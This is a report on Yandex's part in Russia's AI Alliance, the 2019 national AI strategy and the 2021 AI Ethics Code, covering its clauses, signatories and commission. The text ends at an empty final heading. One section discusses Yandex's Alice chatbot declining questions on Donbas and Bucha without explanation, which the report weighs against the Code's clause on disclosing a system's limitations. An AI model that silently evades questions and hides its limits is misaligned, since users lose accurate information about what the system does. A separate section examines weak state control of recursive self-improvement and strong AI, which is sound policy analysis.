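# Yandex in Russia's AI Alliance and the 2021 Russian AI Ethics Code

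## Yandex, the 2019 national AI strategy and the founding of the Alliance

Yandex is a Russian internet company that runs the country's leading search engine and other services, from taxis to music. In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the Strategy), which he amended in 2024. In November 2019 Yandex and five other organisations founded an industry association for artificial intelligence, AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance), which is unrelated to the international AI Alliance that IBM and Meta later started. The other founders were Sberbank, the state-controlled bank now known as Sber; the mobile operator MTS; the oil producer Gazprom Neft; the internet company Mail.ru Group, which took the name VK in 2021; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign wealth fund. In October 2021 Yandex was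 among the first to sign the voluntary AI Ethics Code (the Code), which the Alliance had drafted with state bodies.

### Yandex and the state in 2019

Online advertising still brought in most of Yandex's revenue in 2019, about 69 percent, while the taxi business brought in about 22 percent. Total revenue was 175.4 billion rubles (about $2.8 billion), 37 percent more than the year before (Yandex, 2020). By its own count, the company handled 57.5 percent of Russian searches in the last quarter of the year. It employed just over 10,000 people.

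It was also the Russian company with the most visible consumer products built on AI. By May 2019, Alice, the voice assistant Yandex launched in 2017, could switch on lamps and adjust thermostats, according to Russoft's *Yandex launches AI-powered smart home gadgets and video stream features* (2019). Yandex's self-driving cars had covered two million miles by February 2020. On 7 November 2019, the day before the Alliance became public, the company announced street tests of a suitcase-sized delivery robot. In the announcement, Yandex (2019) said it "builds intelligent products and services powered by machine learning".

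Yandex's ownership was a political problem. Its parent company, Yandex N.V., was registered in the Netherlands, and about 85 percent of its shares traded on the Nasdaq, as RFE/RL noted. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021) write in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a study of state-owned firms' role in Russian AI policy, that the Kremlin regarded private ownership of Yandex as a threat. Putin had insinuated that the Americans on its board were agents of foreign influence. In 2019 Anton Gorelkin, a member of parliament for the ruling party, introduced a bill to cap foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20 percent. A later version raised the cap to 49 percent, which would have left Yandex's shareholder structure unchanged, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*. When rumours spread in October that the Kremlin supported a limit, Yandex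 lost a fifth of its market value in one day, as Cordell (2019) reported in *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns*.

Yandex responded on 18 November 2019, nine days after the Alliance's founders had signed their agreement, by proposing a Public Interest Foundation with no economic stake in the company (Yandex, 2019). The foundation could block any single buyer, or group acting together, from acquiring 10 percent or more of the shares or votes. It would nominate two of the twelve directors of Yandex N.V., who would also sit on a new committee overseeing transfers of important intellectual property, transfers of Russian users' personal data to foreigners, changes to data protection policy and agreements with foreign states. In exceptional circumstances, the foundation could temporarily replace the head of the main Russian subsidiary. Five universities, three non-governmental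 institutions and three Yandex managers would fill its eleven seats.

Yandex called these rights limited. Petrella and colleagues interpret the two board seats as representation for the Kremlin, and Cordell, citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, writes that the government was involved in preparing the plan. Gorelkin withdrew his bill, and shareholders approved the restructuring in December.

The foundation's powers came with a "golden share", a special share carrying veto rights that Sber had held until this restructuring. Sber could therefore still block anyone from building up a stake of 25 percent or more in Yandex when Yandex joined the Sber-led Alliance. Neither Yandex's release nor Cordell's report connects the restructuring with the Alliance, and the close dates alone don't prove a link. But Yandex was settling its standing with the state in the same few weeks that it joined a state-backed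 AI project.

### How the Strategy came about

Sber was included in work on the national AI strategy from the start. After a meeting on 15 January 2019, Putin instructed the government to develop approaches to the strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations", as quoted in Defense One's *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019). An order of 27 February set a deadline of 15 June. In May, Putin ordered Sber to combine the various proposals into a draft, according to Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019).

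On 30 May Putin held a meeting on AI at School 21, a programming school that the state and Sber had set up in Moscow. He said Russia needed "technological sovereignty" in AI and repeated his view that whoever achieved a monopoly in the field would rule the world. He also asked for laws to protect citizens' rights and intellectual property, and offered to talk in person to any company that hesitated to join in, according to Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019). TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov said a federal AI project could cost about $1.3 billion over six years. Neither article mentions any contribution from Yandex.

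Sber's draft reached Putin that summer. Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, found that it was optimistic about the bureaucracy's abilities and mostly left out the private sector, which made it "top-down" compared with American policy. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences objected to its definition of artificial intelligence. Putin approved the final text by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019.

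Yandex reportedly contributed to the strategy, but the public record does not show what it asked for or what it got. Petrella and colleagues, relying on a *Vedomosti* article of July 2019, list Yandex, Mail.ru Group and Gazprom Neft as reported contributors, and add that "ownership of the document belonged to Sberbank". They do not identify any passage, demand or objection that came from Yandex. The decree names no company either, though paragraph 15 praises the strong market position of Russian "search and other services, as well as social networks", which were the main businesses of Yandex and Mail.ru Group.

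### What the Strategy contains

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a full English translation of the Strategy, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The Strategy sets six objectives, most of them with goals for 2024 and 2030.

| Objective | Goal for 2024 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Significantly more articles, citations, registered results and applied solutions in use | No separate goal |
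| Software | Open-source libraries by Russian specialists in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms, open to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks, including speech, medical and video surveillance data |
| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Such microprocessors in wide use in Russia and abroad, and data centres based on them |
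| Skilled staff and public awareness | Significantly more specialists; attractive pay and conditions | World-class degree programmes; no shortage of specialists |
| Regulation | The legal conditions for carrying out the Strategy | A flexible legal system that guarantees public safety and stimulates development |

Hardly any of this is measurable. The government set numerical targets only in the federal project it approved in August 2020. According to Petrella and colleagues, the project aimed to raise conference publications from 33 to 90 a year by 2024, and new AI graduates from 650 to 4,241 a year.

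Paragraph 19 lists the principles that everyone carrying out the Strategy must observe. The first is the protection of human rights, including the right to work. The security principle forbids using AI "for the purpose of intentionally inflicting harm" on people and organisations. Transparency means "the intelligibility of artificial intelligence work and the process whereby it achieves results", and non-discriminatory user access to information about the algorithms. Technological sovereignty means Russian self-sufficiency, to be reached partly through "the predominant use of domestic artificial intelligence technologies". The remaining principles are close links between research and industry, thrift, and support for competition. The last forbids actions that restrict competition between Russian AI organisations, one of which had drafted the policy.

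Data policy affected Yandex more directly. Under paragraph 39, new law should give Russian public authorities and organisations priority access to data from economic and scientific activity, and keep those data mainly in Russia. In its analysis, CSET (2019) likened this to the American executive order of the same year, which encouraged agencies to open government data to developers in the United States. But as worded, paragraph 39 covers more than government data, and few Russian companies held more data than Yandex.

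The Strategy covers ethics only briefly. Paragraph 48 calls for ethical standards and an adaptation of the law, then immediately warns that "excessive regulation in this sphere might significantly slow the pace of development". Paragraph 49 lists "formulating ethical rules for human interaction with artificial intelligence" as a task of regulation, and paragraph 57 orders forecasts of the social and ethical effects of AI. Sber's summer draft had gone further. Bendett quotes a passage from it on dividing responsibility for damage between owners, developers and suppliers of data. The decree contains no such clause, and it is not known who removed it.

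The Strategy also defines strong AI as a universal system that is able, like a person, "to think, to interact, and to adapt to changing conditions". It classes existing machine learning as weak AI, which can solve only highly specialised problems. Paragraph 30 makes creating strong AI an explicit aim of basic research, including work on self-learning systems, the independent breakdown of difficult tasks, and algorithms modelled on bee swarms and ant hills. Paragraph 9 acknowledges that success might also have negative consequences because of the accompanying social and technological changes, but the Strategy then sets out no safeguards specific to strong AI.

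### The founding of the Alliance

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, a forum on artificial intelligence. According to TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, Gref said that the Ministry of Economic Development would supervise the Alliance, that Akimov would be its partner in the government, and that companies of any size could join. Senior managers of the six founders signed the agreement at the forum, where Putin spoke on 9 November.

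Gref spoke of a public-private partnership, but the Alliance began as a looser arrangement. According to EWDN, a news service on technology in Eastern Europe, it would not be a legal entity and would act through a company, a fund, an association or whatever other form suited each project. The founders did not intend to ask for money from the state budget. They planned to develop and test AI components together, train staff, agree on common principles for using data and help write new regulations. The Alliance later became more formal and now describes itself as an association, with industrial members such as the petrochemical company SIBUR and the steelmaker Severstal.

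Some founders said what they would contribute. MTS might supply anonymised data from its 78 million customers. Mail.ru Group would help put the technology to practical use, including in services for other businesses. RDIF, which said it had already attracted at least $2 billion for Russian AI companies, would help them expand abroad. Gazprom Neft brought industrial applications. TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* reported that the company had used AI to find overlooked oil at a field in Yamal and hoped to halve the time needed to bring new fields into production. Sber had written the policy and had just announced a new supercomputer.

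EWDN lists no particular contribution from Yandex. The part of the common programme closest to Yandex's business was a plan to work together on rules for driverless transport. Yandex already had driverless cars on the road, while Sber entered that market only at the end of November, through a joint venture with the developer Cognitive Technologies.

### The Alliance in the state's plan

Paragraph 54 of the Strategy provides for an association "to coordinate the activities of the business community and the scientific organizations" that carry it out. Under paragraph 56, the association takes part when the government draws up the action plan and performance indicators and monitors results. Under paragraph 59, it also helps prepare amendments every three years. The Alliance was formed within a month and seems to have been created for this role. However, the Ministry of Economic Development of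 the Russian Federation's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) does not identify it as the association in paragraph 54, and says only that business had formed an alliance of the main market participants to help solve the industry's problems.

According to the same notice, the ministry was preparing a federal AI project. Sber was writing a "roadmap", a detailed plan of technologies and funding, under an agreement with the government, and RDIF had its own agreement on attracting investment. A government subcommittee co-chaired by the minister and Gref coordinated all of this. Yandex appears in the notice once, in the list of the Alliance's members.

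Sber initially estimated that the roadmap needed 392 billion rubles. By February 2020 the figure had fallen to 244 billion, of which Sber was ready to pay 112 billion, almost half of that for AI in its own business. The federal project missed the decree's December 2019 deadline. By the time the government approved it, federal funding through 2024 had dropped from a planned 90.5 billion rubles to 29.4 billion, a cut that Petrella and colleagues attribute to the pandemic.

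The Alliance's early results were modest. In November 2020, Petrella and colleagues saw "little visible cooperation" and credited the Alliance with one success, its lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes". These are special legal regimes that let companies test new technology with some rules relaxed. They based their judgement on a Dutch government factsheet from July 2020, when the Alliance was eight months old, so it may have been premature.

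After a board meeting in March 2021, the Alliance presented AI-Hub, a platform to connect development teams with clients, investors and the members' start-up programmes, according to Russoft's *Russia’s AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform*. Sber said that 500 schools would receive AI simulators and teaching modules that year. A junior contest reportedly drew 10,000 participants from 50 countries, and the Alliance was preparing an award for AI projects and an open library of datasets. The report gives no budget for these projects and mentions no investment made through AI-Hub. It quotes the Alliance's director, Kirill Bulatov, and the head of RDIF, but nobody from Yandex.

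### Rivals pooling resources, or state policy through Sber

Bulatov gave a commercial explanation for the Alliance, saying that companies that could each invest billions in AI on their own "have begun to develop the AI market together". This is plausible, since all six founders needed trained staff, usable data and workable rules, and none could secure these alone. They still competed in other areas. The month the Alliance was founded, Sber confirmed a joint venture with Mail.ru Group in food delivery and taxis, with up to $1 billion in investment, and a separate partnership on AI products, according to The Moscow Times' *The Big Three* (2019). Both moves put the two companies in direct competition with Yandex. In 2020 Sber launched its own voice assistants to compete with Yandex's Alice.

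Petrella and colleagues describe Russia's AI policy as led by state-owned firms, chiefly Sber, with Yandex in a minor role. They argue that the Kremlin trusted Sber and that some officials may have preferred to put a bank in charge rather than the security services. Their evidence on authorship and money is strong, since Sber prepared the Strategy, the roadmap and the federal project. Yandex did not apply to write a roadmap for any of the state's priority technologies, which they take, less convincingly, as a sign that bad relations with the Kremlin kept it out. The state defence conglomerate Rostec did not compete for the AI roadmap either, and nobody attributes that to distrust. Yandex may have seen little profit in writing plans for the government.

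If the Alliance existed mainly to pool resources, Yandex gained a say in the rules for driverless cars and data in return for very little, though as the largest search company it would probably have had to contribute more to a common data library than most other members. If the Alliance existed mainly to carry out state policy, membership mattered more as a sign of good will, at a time when the state was deciding how much foreign ownership to tolerate in Yandex. Membership also placed the company alongside its main competitor, whose chief executive co-chaired the body that coordinated the programme. The evidence on budgets and drafting supports the second, less flattering account. The sandboxes are the best evidence for the first, because Yandex stood to gain from them as much as anyone.

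Yandex's English-language *Press Releases* (2019) include announcements of an augmented-reality video app and a deal to broadcast ice hockey, but none about the Alliance.

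## The 2021 AI Ethics Code: drafting, signing and content

### Drafting

In December 2020 Putin called for an ethical code for AI and said businesses and professionals should help write it, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The Alliance wrote one in 2021 with the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center, the government's think tank. HSE University in Moscow also contributed experts.

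Sber was the most visible author. Andrei Neznamov, who ran its centre for AI regulation, headed the Alliance's working group on regulation and presented the draft at two public discussions, in the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Civic Chamber (a state advisory body). Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, later said that the bank had "considerably contributed" to the Code. AI Alliance Russia's slide presentation *AI Ethics Code* lists Yandex first among the developers, but the list includes all six founders. The public record does not show which clauses, if any, came from Yandex.

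Participants disagreed about whether the Code should lead to legislation or replace it. According to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021), Senator Irina Rukavishnikova said at the Federation Council on 16 September 2021 that the principles should receive "logical development in legal norms". Kharitonova, in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление*, a study of AI principles in Russian and foreign law, considers it too early to write such principles into legislation. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko took a similar position in an interview with the business daily Kommersant (2021). He called the Code soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce. He saw it as an alternative to stricter state regulation and said the government would not make it compulsory unless it saw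 direct risks of violations.

According to Chernyshenko, more than 500 experts took part and the drafters worked through more than 300 proposals. The Alliance's slides give the number of experts as over 1,000. Neither figure comes with a list of the proposals, but one change is visible. At the Civic Chamber, Neznamov outlined a principle of truthfulness about AI's risks and its "successes and failures in application", according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*. In the signed text, the heading of that principle covers only the level of development, capabilities and risks, and it is not known who removed the reference to failures. Kommersant was still printing the longer wording a month after the signing, probably from an earlier version.

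### Yandex's case for the Code

Alexander Krainov, the head of Yandex's machine intelligence laboratory, made the company's case in public, telling the Civic Chamber that AI now performs tasks for millions of people, so "the scale of error increases dramatically. We need restraining mechanisms." For example, a loan officer's mistake harms one applicant, but a faulty model can repeat it with every similar applicant.

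In the autumn, Krainov argued in remarks reported by Kommersant that good average results do not excuse individual errors, because any error may amount to discrimination. He said the cause is often the training data rather than a prejudiced developer. The data may accidentally include a phone number or name that reveals a person's country or nationality, and the algorithm adapts to it without anyone noticing. He recommended software that checks a model's decisions for possible discrimination.

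He also said that the risk grows with a company's market share. In his view, a monopolist cannot allow discrimination against even a very small group and must stop using a system that causes it, however much the majority benefits. Krainov said the drafters added protection for each individual to the Code for this reason. This was a demanding standard for Yandex, which handled more than half of Russian searches. The Code is milder. Its first principle protects people "collectively and as individuals", but no clause requires a company to switch off a system that wrongs a minority. Krainov added that companies should also count the harm from not using AI where it could prevent mistakes.

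His other argument was commercial. He said that users' trust is a company's most valuable capital and that the Code is a way to increase it. In his view, the Code also helps developers avoid repeating mistakes and lets companies tell society that "we are good". Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft more bluntly called the signing an advertising campaign "in the good sense" and warned that compulsion would kill whatever was good in the idea. The Code may also restrain companies, but they get much of the reputational benefit just by signing.

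Kommersant names Yandex, Sber and the software company ABBYY as the only three Russian companies that had their own rules before the Code.

### The signing on 26 October 2021

The first signatories joined the Code in Moscow at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", which the state news agency TASS hosted. Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, attended. Elena Bunina, the chief executive of Yandex in Russia, took part in the plenary session.

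All six founders of the Alliance signed. The telecoms company Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security software firm InfoWatch, the property website Cian, the Skolkovo innovation foundation and a group of universities and research institutes also signed. Chernyshenko predicted that more than 100 organisations would sign by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). In late November he counted 25 signatories and still expected about 100.

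Yandex left the publicity for the code to others. AI Alliance Russia's announcement quoted managers from Sber, MTS and RDIF but nobody from Yandex, and the English-language press release that Yandex published that day was about its new chief sustainability officer. This is weak evidence of reluctance, since Bunina and Krainov both spoke at the forum.

### Scope and principles

The official English text, AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, limits the Code to civil AI systems, which excludes military ones. The Code also covers only ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations do not already address, so each new AI law narrows its scope.

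Clause 1.1 of the Code's second section lists the Strategy among the Code's foundations, along with the constitution, the National Security Strategy and a government policy paper on regulating AI and robotics. The Code also takes its terms from such documents. A later edition for foreign readers, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, omits the Strategy and refers only to international treaties and each participant's national law.

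An "AI Actor" is any person or organisation that takes part in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia, or of one that affects people there. The definition expressly includes foreigners. It covers developers, customers, suppliers of data, testers, manufacturers and operators, as well as the officials and experts who write rules and standards for AI. Yandex fits several of these descriptions. AI Actors have no commitments under the Code until they join it.

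The rules of conduct fall under six principles.

| Principle | Examples of its rules |
|---|---|
| The interests and rights of people come first | Preserve human free will and mental abilities; obey Russian law; avoid discrimination; assess risks |
| Those who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility | Match precautions to the risk; allow no system capable of purposefully causing harm; protect personal data |
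| Humans always answer for the consequences of AI | Supervise AI systems; leave moral choices to people |
| AI should serve its intended purpose and benefit people | Keep to a system's stated purpose; encourage safe and ethical AI with regard to national priorities |
| Developing AI matters more than competition | Compare systems fairly; warn other developers of critical vulnerabilities; make more data available |
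| Information about AI should be as open and truthful as possible | Tell users about benefits, harms and limitations; raise public awareness |

Some of the Code's clauses state duties, while many others only recommend or permit something. The English text alternates between "must" and "should" when stating these duties, but the Russian original, AI Alliance Russia's *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, uses the same word, *dolzhny*, for most of them. Even the duties are voluntary, since organisations that join agree to follow the Code's "recommendations".

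### The clauses that decide how much the Code asks

Clause 1.4 gives AI Actors a duty to make sure that their algorithms and datasets do not "intentionally discriminate" against people or groups. This does not cover the problem that Krainov described. If a lender's model learns to reject foreigners from their phone numbers without anyone intending it, the lender has still complied. The next sentence of the clause comes closer to his proposal by encouraging methods and software that detect and prevent discrimination, intentional or not, by race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social status or private life. In its undated AI guidelines, *Principles*, Yandex promises to do its best to avoid bias and does not limit this to intentional bias.

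Clause 1.4 ends with an exception. If an AI Actor openly declares that its system works differently for different groups of users, the difference does not count as discrimination, even where the groups are based on the traits just listed. This makes sense for a children's mode in a voice assistant, but the exception does not limit the trait or the purpose, so openly offering worse terms to one nationality would also qualify unless another law forbade it.

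Clause 1.5 encourages AI Actors to assess the risks of their systems and monitor them over the long term. For critical applications, "in special cases", it also encourages an assessment by a neutral outsider or an official body, provided that this does not impair the system's performance or security and protects the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal scholar at HSE University who helped draft the Code, said that it "prescribes the need for an independent assessment", but the clause only encourages one, and only under these conditions. A search engine's workings are among its owner's most valuable secrets, and Yandex could cite them to refuse an outside review without departing from the clause.

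The code likewise only recommends telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Under clause 2.5, this applies when the interaction affects a user's rights and critical areas of life, and the user should then be able to end it. Neznamov pointed out in Kommersant that California already required chatbots to identify themselves.

Clause 2.8 allows AI Actors to set up voluntary certification for compliance with Russian law and the Code, and to label systems that pass. Yandex later chose ISO/IEC 42001 instead, an international standard for managing AI. In July 2025 it became the first Russian company certified under that standard, according to www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025). A year later the certification covered all of its Alice AI models, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» подтвердил безопасность всех генеративных моделей семейства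 Alice AI* (2026). Auditors under this standard examine how a company manages its AI, not the technology itself, so the certificate does not confirm that the models are safe, despite Vedomosti's headline to that effect. It also does not certify compliance with the Code.

Under clause 3.1, AI Actors should supervise every system to an extent that depends on its purpose, for example by keeping logs or recording important human decisions. A person should be able to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions by the system "where reasonably applicable". Some flexibility is unavoidable, since nobody could approve each page of search results before a user sees it, but the clause doesn't specify who judges what is reasonable. In practice, that will usually be the company. Yandex's guidelines, by contrast, describe an aim of building algorithms "that can be trusted to make decisions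 on their own".

Clause 3.2 adds that a person or legal entity must always be responsible for what an AI system does. It encourages AI Actors to work out each participant's share of that responsibility, a question the Strategy had left open.

### Clause 2.9 and recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design or training, or builds a better successor, and each new version is better at making the next improvement. If the gains compound, the system's abilities could grow faster than people can test or control them.

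Clause 2.9 is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems), but neither of its two sentences uses the term "recursive self-improvement". The first encourages AI Actors to cooperate in finding and checking information about ways to create universal or "strong" AI, and in preventing the threats it may carry. Under the second, the state should control the use of strong AI. Strong AI is a different subject from recursive self-improvement, since a specialised program could improve its own code without being able to do much else, and developers might build strong AI that does not improve itself.

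For a developer such as Yandex, the clause in effect recommends exchanging information with others, presumably including rivals such as Sber, and working with them against possible threats. It does not recommend reporting experiments in which one model helps to train another, testing for self-improvement, limiting it or stopping if it speeds up. State control applies to the use of strong AI, not to research, so Yandex could develop such a system without departing from the clause. The text does not name a supervising body or explain what control would involve.

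Opinions at the forum may help explain why the clause is so thin. Anna Serebryanikova, president of an association of big data companies, expected strong AI in seven to ten years, while Igor Pivovarov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology expected it to take several decades. Many participants thought that, until then, it made more sense to discuss the ethics of developers and users than the ethics of AI. Alexander Osadchuk, a Defence Ministry official, called for "guaranteed control" over the development of strong AI. That goes further than clause 2.9, though the Code excludes military systems anyway. Kommersant reports no view from Krainov on the question. Still, clause 2.9 does call for state control, which the Strategy had not done.

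### An illustration: a chatbot that declines a political question

A dispute over a Yandex chatbot's refusal to answer political questions can illustrate how the clauses work. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Bucha is the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. Fadeyev noted that ChatGPT gave both sides' views. Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, wanted children to hear only one answer.

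Krainov replied that a mistake on some subjects could expose the company to criminal prosecution. He said that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now" because a bad answer would probably have led to a ban (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, 2024).

Clause 1.4 does not prevent such a refusal, because it concerns algorithms that sort people or data about them, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same refusal does not do this. The clause would matter if the chatbot answered only some users, depending on their nationality or presumed political views, but even then Yandex could rely on the exception by openly declaring the rule.

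Clause 2.5 is just as easy to satisfy. It is debatable whether a question about a war affects the user's rights, but someone talking to Alice normally knows it is a machine and can end the conversation at any time. The clause does not entitle the user to a reason for the refusal.

Clause 6.1, the most relevant clause, encourages AI Actors to give users credible information about a system, including the "existing limitations" of its use. A chatbot that tells users it does not discuss a topic, and why, would follow this recommendation, while one that just changes the subject hides the limitation. Krainov's public explanation was franker than a bare refusal, but it reached newspaper readers and not necessarily the person asking. Because clause 6.1 is only a recommendation, Yandex would not break any duty by staying vague. Clause 1.3, which requires AI Actors to obey Russian law, also gives it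 a reason to refuse. Silence is harder to reconcile with the company's own guidelines, which promise technology that reflects reality "as fairly, completely and accurately as possible".

### The machinery on paper

The Code has no complaints procedure for users who object to such a refusal. It also does not provide for inspections, penalties or the expulsion of members.

To join, an organisation applies to a commission, which also keeps a public register of members. The Alliance runs the commission's secretariat with other interested organisations, so the association that drafted the Code also administers it. The commission may form working groups with people from business, science and government. An early register, AI Alliance Russia's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, lists Yandex second, after Sber.

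Each member appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Code and serves as a contact on ethical questions. The Code recommends appointing the officer on joining or within two months. Members may also set up internal ethics commissions and compile a public collection of best and worst practices. The Code also recommends writing guidelines and checklists but does not specify who should write them.

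The Code's only material incentive is in clause 2.1 of the second section, under which joining and following the Code "may be taken into account" when an AI Actor receives support measures or deals with other AI Actors. The clause does not specify which kinds of support it covers, how much membership should count, or whether a member that ignored the Code could lose the advantage. Olga Minaeva of ABBYY wanted to go further in sensitive fields such as medicine, where she suggested that state companies could be instructed to work only with developers that had adopted the Code. Chernyshenko promised only to recommend that public bodies and state companies bring their AI projects into line with the ethical principles.

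## How the Code has been applied since 2021, and the dispute over its effect

Signing the Code was voluntary, with no penalties and only a vague reward for joining, and few organisations signed at first. AI Alliance Russia counted about 30 signatories after eight more joined at the AI Journey forum in November 2021, well short of the more than 100 that Chernyshenko had forecast by the end of the year. The total passed 100 about a year late. At the 2022 forum Chernyshenko announced 113 signatories, including new ones such as Russian Railways and the fertiliser producer Uralchem, according to AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*.

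### Who the signatories are

The number of signatories more than doubled on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at a technology congress and brought the total to 820, according to AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) gives the same figures, citing the government's National Center for AI Development. They imply 397 earlier signatories, which is consistent with the July count of more than 380 from the Code's commission.

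Of the 423, ten Russian companies signed individually, and the others seem to have joined through two associations, the software industry body Russoft and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. The associations' members became "associate" signatories, who declare support for the Code but cannot help carry it out through ethics officers or on the commission. AI Alliance Russia does not explain whether each company had to agree.

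This explains a large gap between the announced totals and the public register. In November 2024 AI Alliance Russia listed about 325 Russian signatories, with a single entry for each of the two associations. Even including the foreign signatories, which are listed separately, the register named fewer than half of the organisations in the announced total. Yandex is listed as a full signatory, as are the Volgograd puppet theatre and planetarium.

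The total number of signatories passed 900 in 2025. Shortly before a signing ceremony that June, Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) counted more than 50 foreign companies. Another 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at the ceremony, which is consistent with the count of over 80 given afterwards in AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). By October, the numbered list of Russian signatories kept by AI Alliance Russia (2025) had more than 420 entries, well short of the total.

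The latest figure, from the counter on the Code's website in April 2026, is 1,294. At least some of the growth again came through associations, three of which joined at one ceremony. The counter fairly reflects how widely the Alliance has promoted the Code, but it is a poor measure of how many AI developers follow it.

### The commission and Yandex's place on it

The signatories' representatives elect the commission that administers the Code. In July 2024 they re-elected Neznamov of Sber as its chairman, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). The commission's executive secretary at the time, Sofia Fokina, also worked at Sber. Krainov was Yandex's only representative on the commission both in 2022, when it had ten members, and in 2026, when it had 23.

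Yandex has more of a presence in the working groups, where the commission prepares its advice. AI Alliance Russia lists seven of them.

| Working group | Head | Members from Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Best practices | Alexander Krainov, Yandex | Krainov, Alexander Gavrilin |
| Risk assessment and humanitarian impact | Anna Abramova, MGIMO University; Daria Chirva, ITMO University | Gavrilin |
| Education | Anastasia Ugleva, HSE University; Daria Chirva, ITMO University | Krainov |
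| Effectiveness of the Code's implementation | Andrei Kuleshov, Center for Global IT Cooperation | None |
| Medicine | Andrei Vorobyov, MeDiCase | None |
| Justice | Elena Avakyan, Federal Chamber of Lawyers | None |
| Journalism and mass communications | Ilya Pomerantsev, Celsor | None |

Krainov's group collects examples of good practice and decides whether to add them to the Code. He previously led it with Elena Suragina of MTS. In 2022 there was also an eighth group, on recommendation services, with more than 30 members, three of them from Yandex and its taxi business. Such services choose which news, videos or goods to show each user, so the group's work was directly relevant to Yandex's products.

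The commission has published recommendations on the transparency of algorithms and the information systems built on them, and on "digital simulations", apparently the same document that Global Digital Forum lists as guidelines on digital replicas. It has also published recommendations on recommender systems and self-driving cars, which matter particularly to Yandex. The self-driving recommendations discuss the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a vehicle should harm when it cannot avoid harming someone. Membership of a group does not prove that Yandex wrote the recommendations, and nobody has published a record of what its representatives proposed.

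Krainov's part in the commission's White Paper on AI ethics is easier to establish. The Alliance presented the paper, which covers 42 ethical questions, at AI Journey in 2024. More than 90 experts worked on it. Its credits list Neznamov as editor-in-chief and Krainov as scientific editor and a contributor. The other two editors came from Sber. This is the clearest documented contribution by a Yandex employee to the work that followed the Code, though it was again under Sber's leadership.

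By July 2024, companies had also signed two declarations that build on the Code, one on responsible generative AI and one on the responsible export of AI technology. AI Alliance Russia attributes them to "market leaders" without naming any, so its account does not show whether Yandex signed. By 2025 there was a third declaration, on general-purpose robotics.

### Complaints, checks and Yandex's own compliance

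The Code itself has no complaints procedure, but the commission has since begun accepting complaints through the Code's website from anyone who has seen an unethical use of AI. It promises to review and answer each message, but publishes only the most important and most frequent questions, with its answers.

In response to one published question about whether people can trust information from generative AI and AI-powered search engines, the commission advises users to verify any information and try to find the primary source. This advice is sensible, but it makes users responsible for verification and places no duty on search companies such as Yandex.

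The commission could also check on its members without waiting for a complaint. The working group on effectiveness is responsible for drawing up compliance criteria and then assessing signatories against them. Neznamov, who chairs the commission, belongs to the group, so he helps assess the companies whose representatives elected him, as well as his own employer. Professional bodies often work in a similar way, but many can expel a member.

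AI Alliance Russia's overview of the Code's history lists dozens of signing ceremonies and two rounds of AI ethics awards. It includes no complaint upheld against a signatory, no finding that one broke the Code, no sanction and no assessment of any named company. The commission may have settled some complaints privately, so these omissions do not prove that nobody complained or that every signatory complied. They do mean that signatories have had little reason to fear public criticism from the commission.

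An outsider cannot tell whether Yandex has ever changed a product because of the Code. The Alliance's pages on the Code contain no report by Yandex on how it applies the Code, and they do not identify the company's ethics officer. Krainov may hold the post, since ethics officers can be nominated to the commission, but the lists give only his job title, director for the development of AI technologies. Yandex's own AI guidelines set out aims, and its ISO certificate concerns a different standard.

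### The "regulatory gift"

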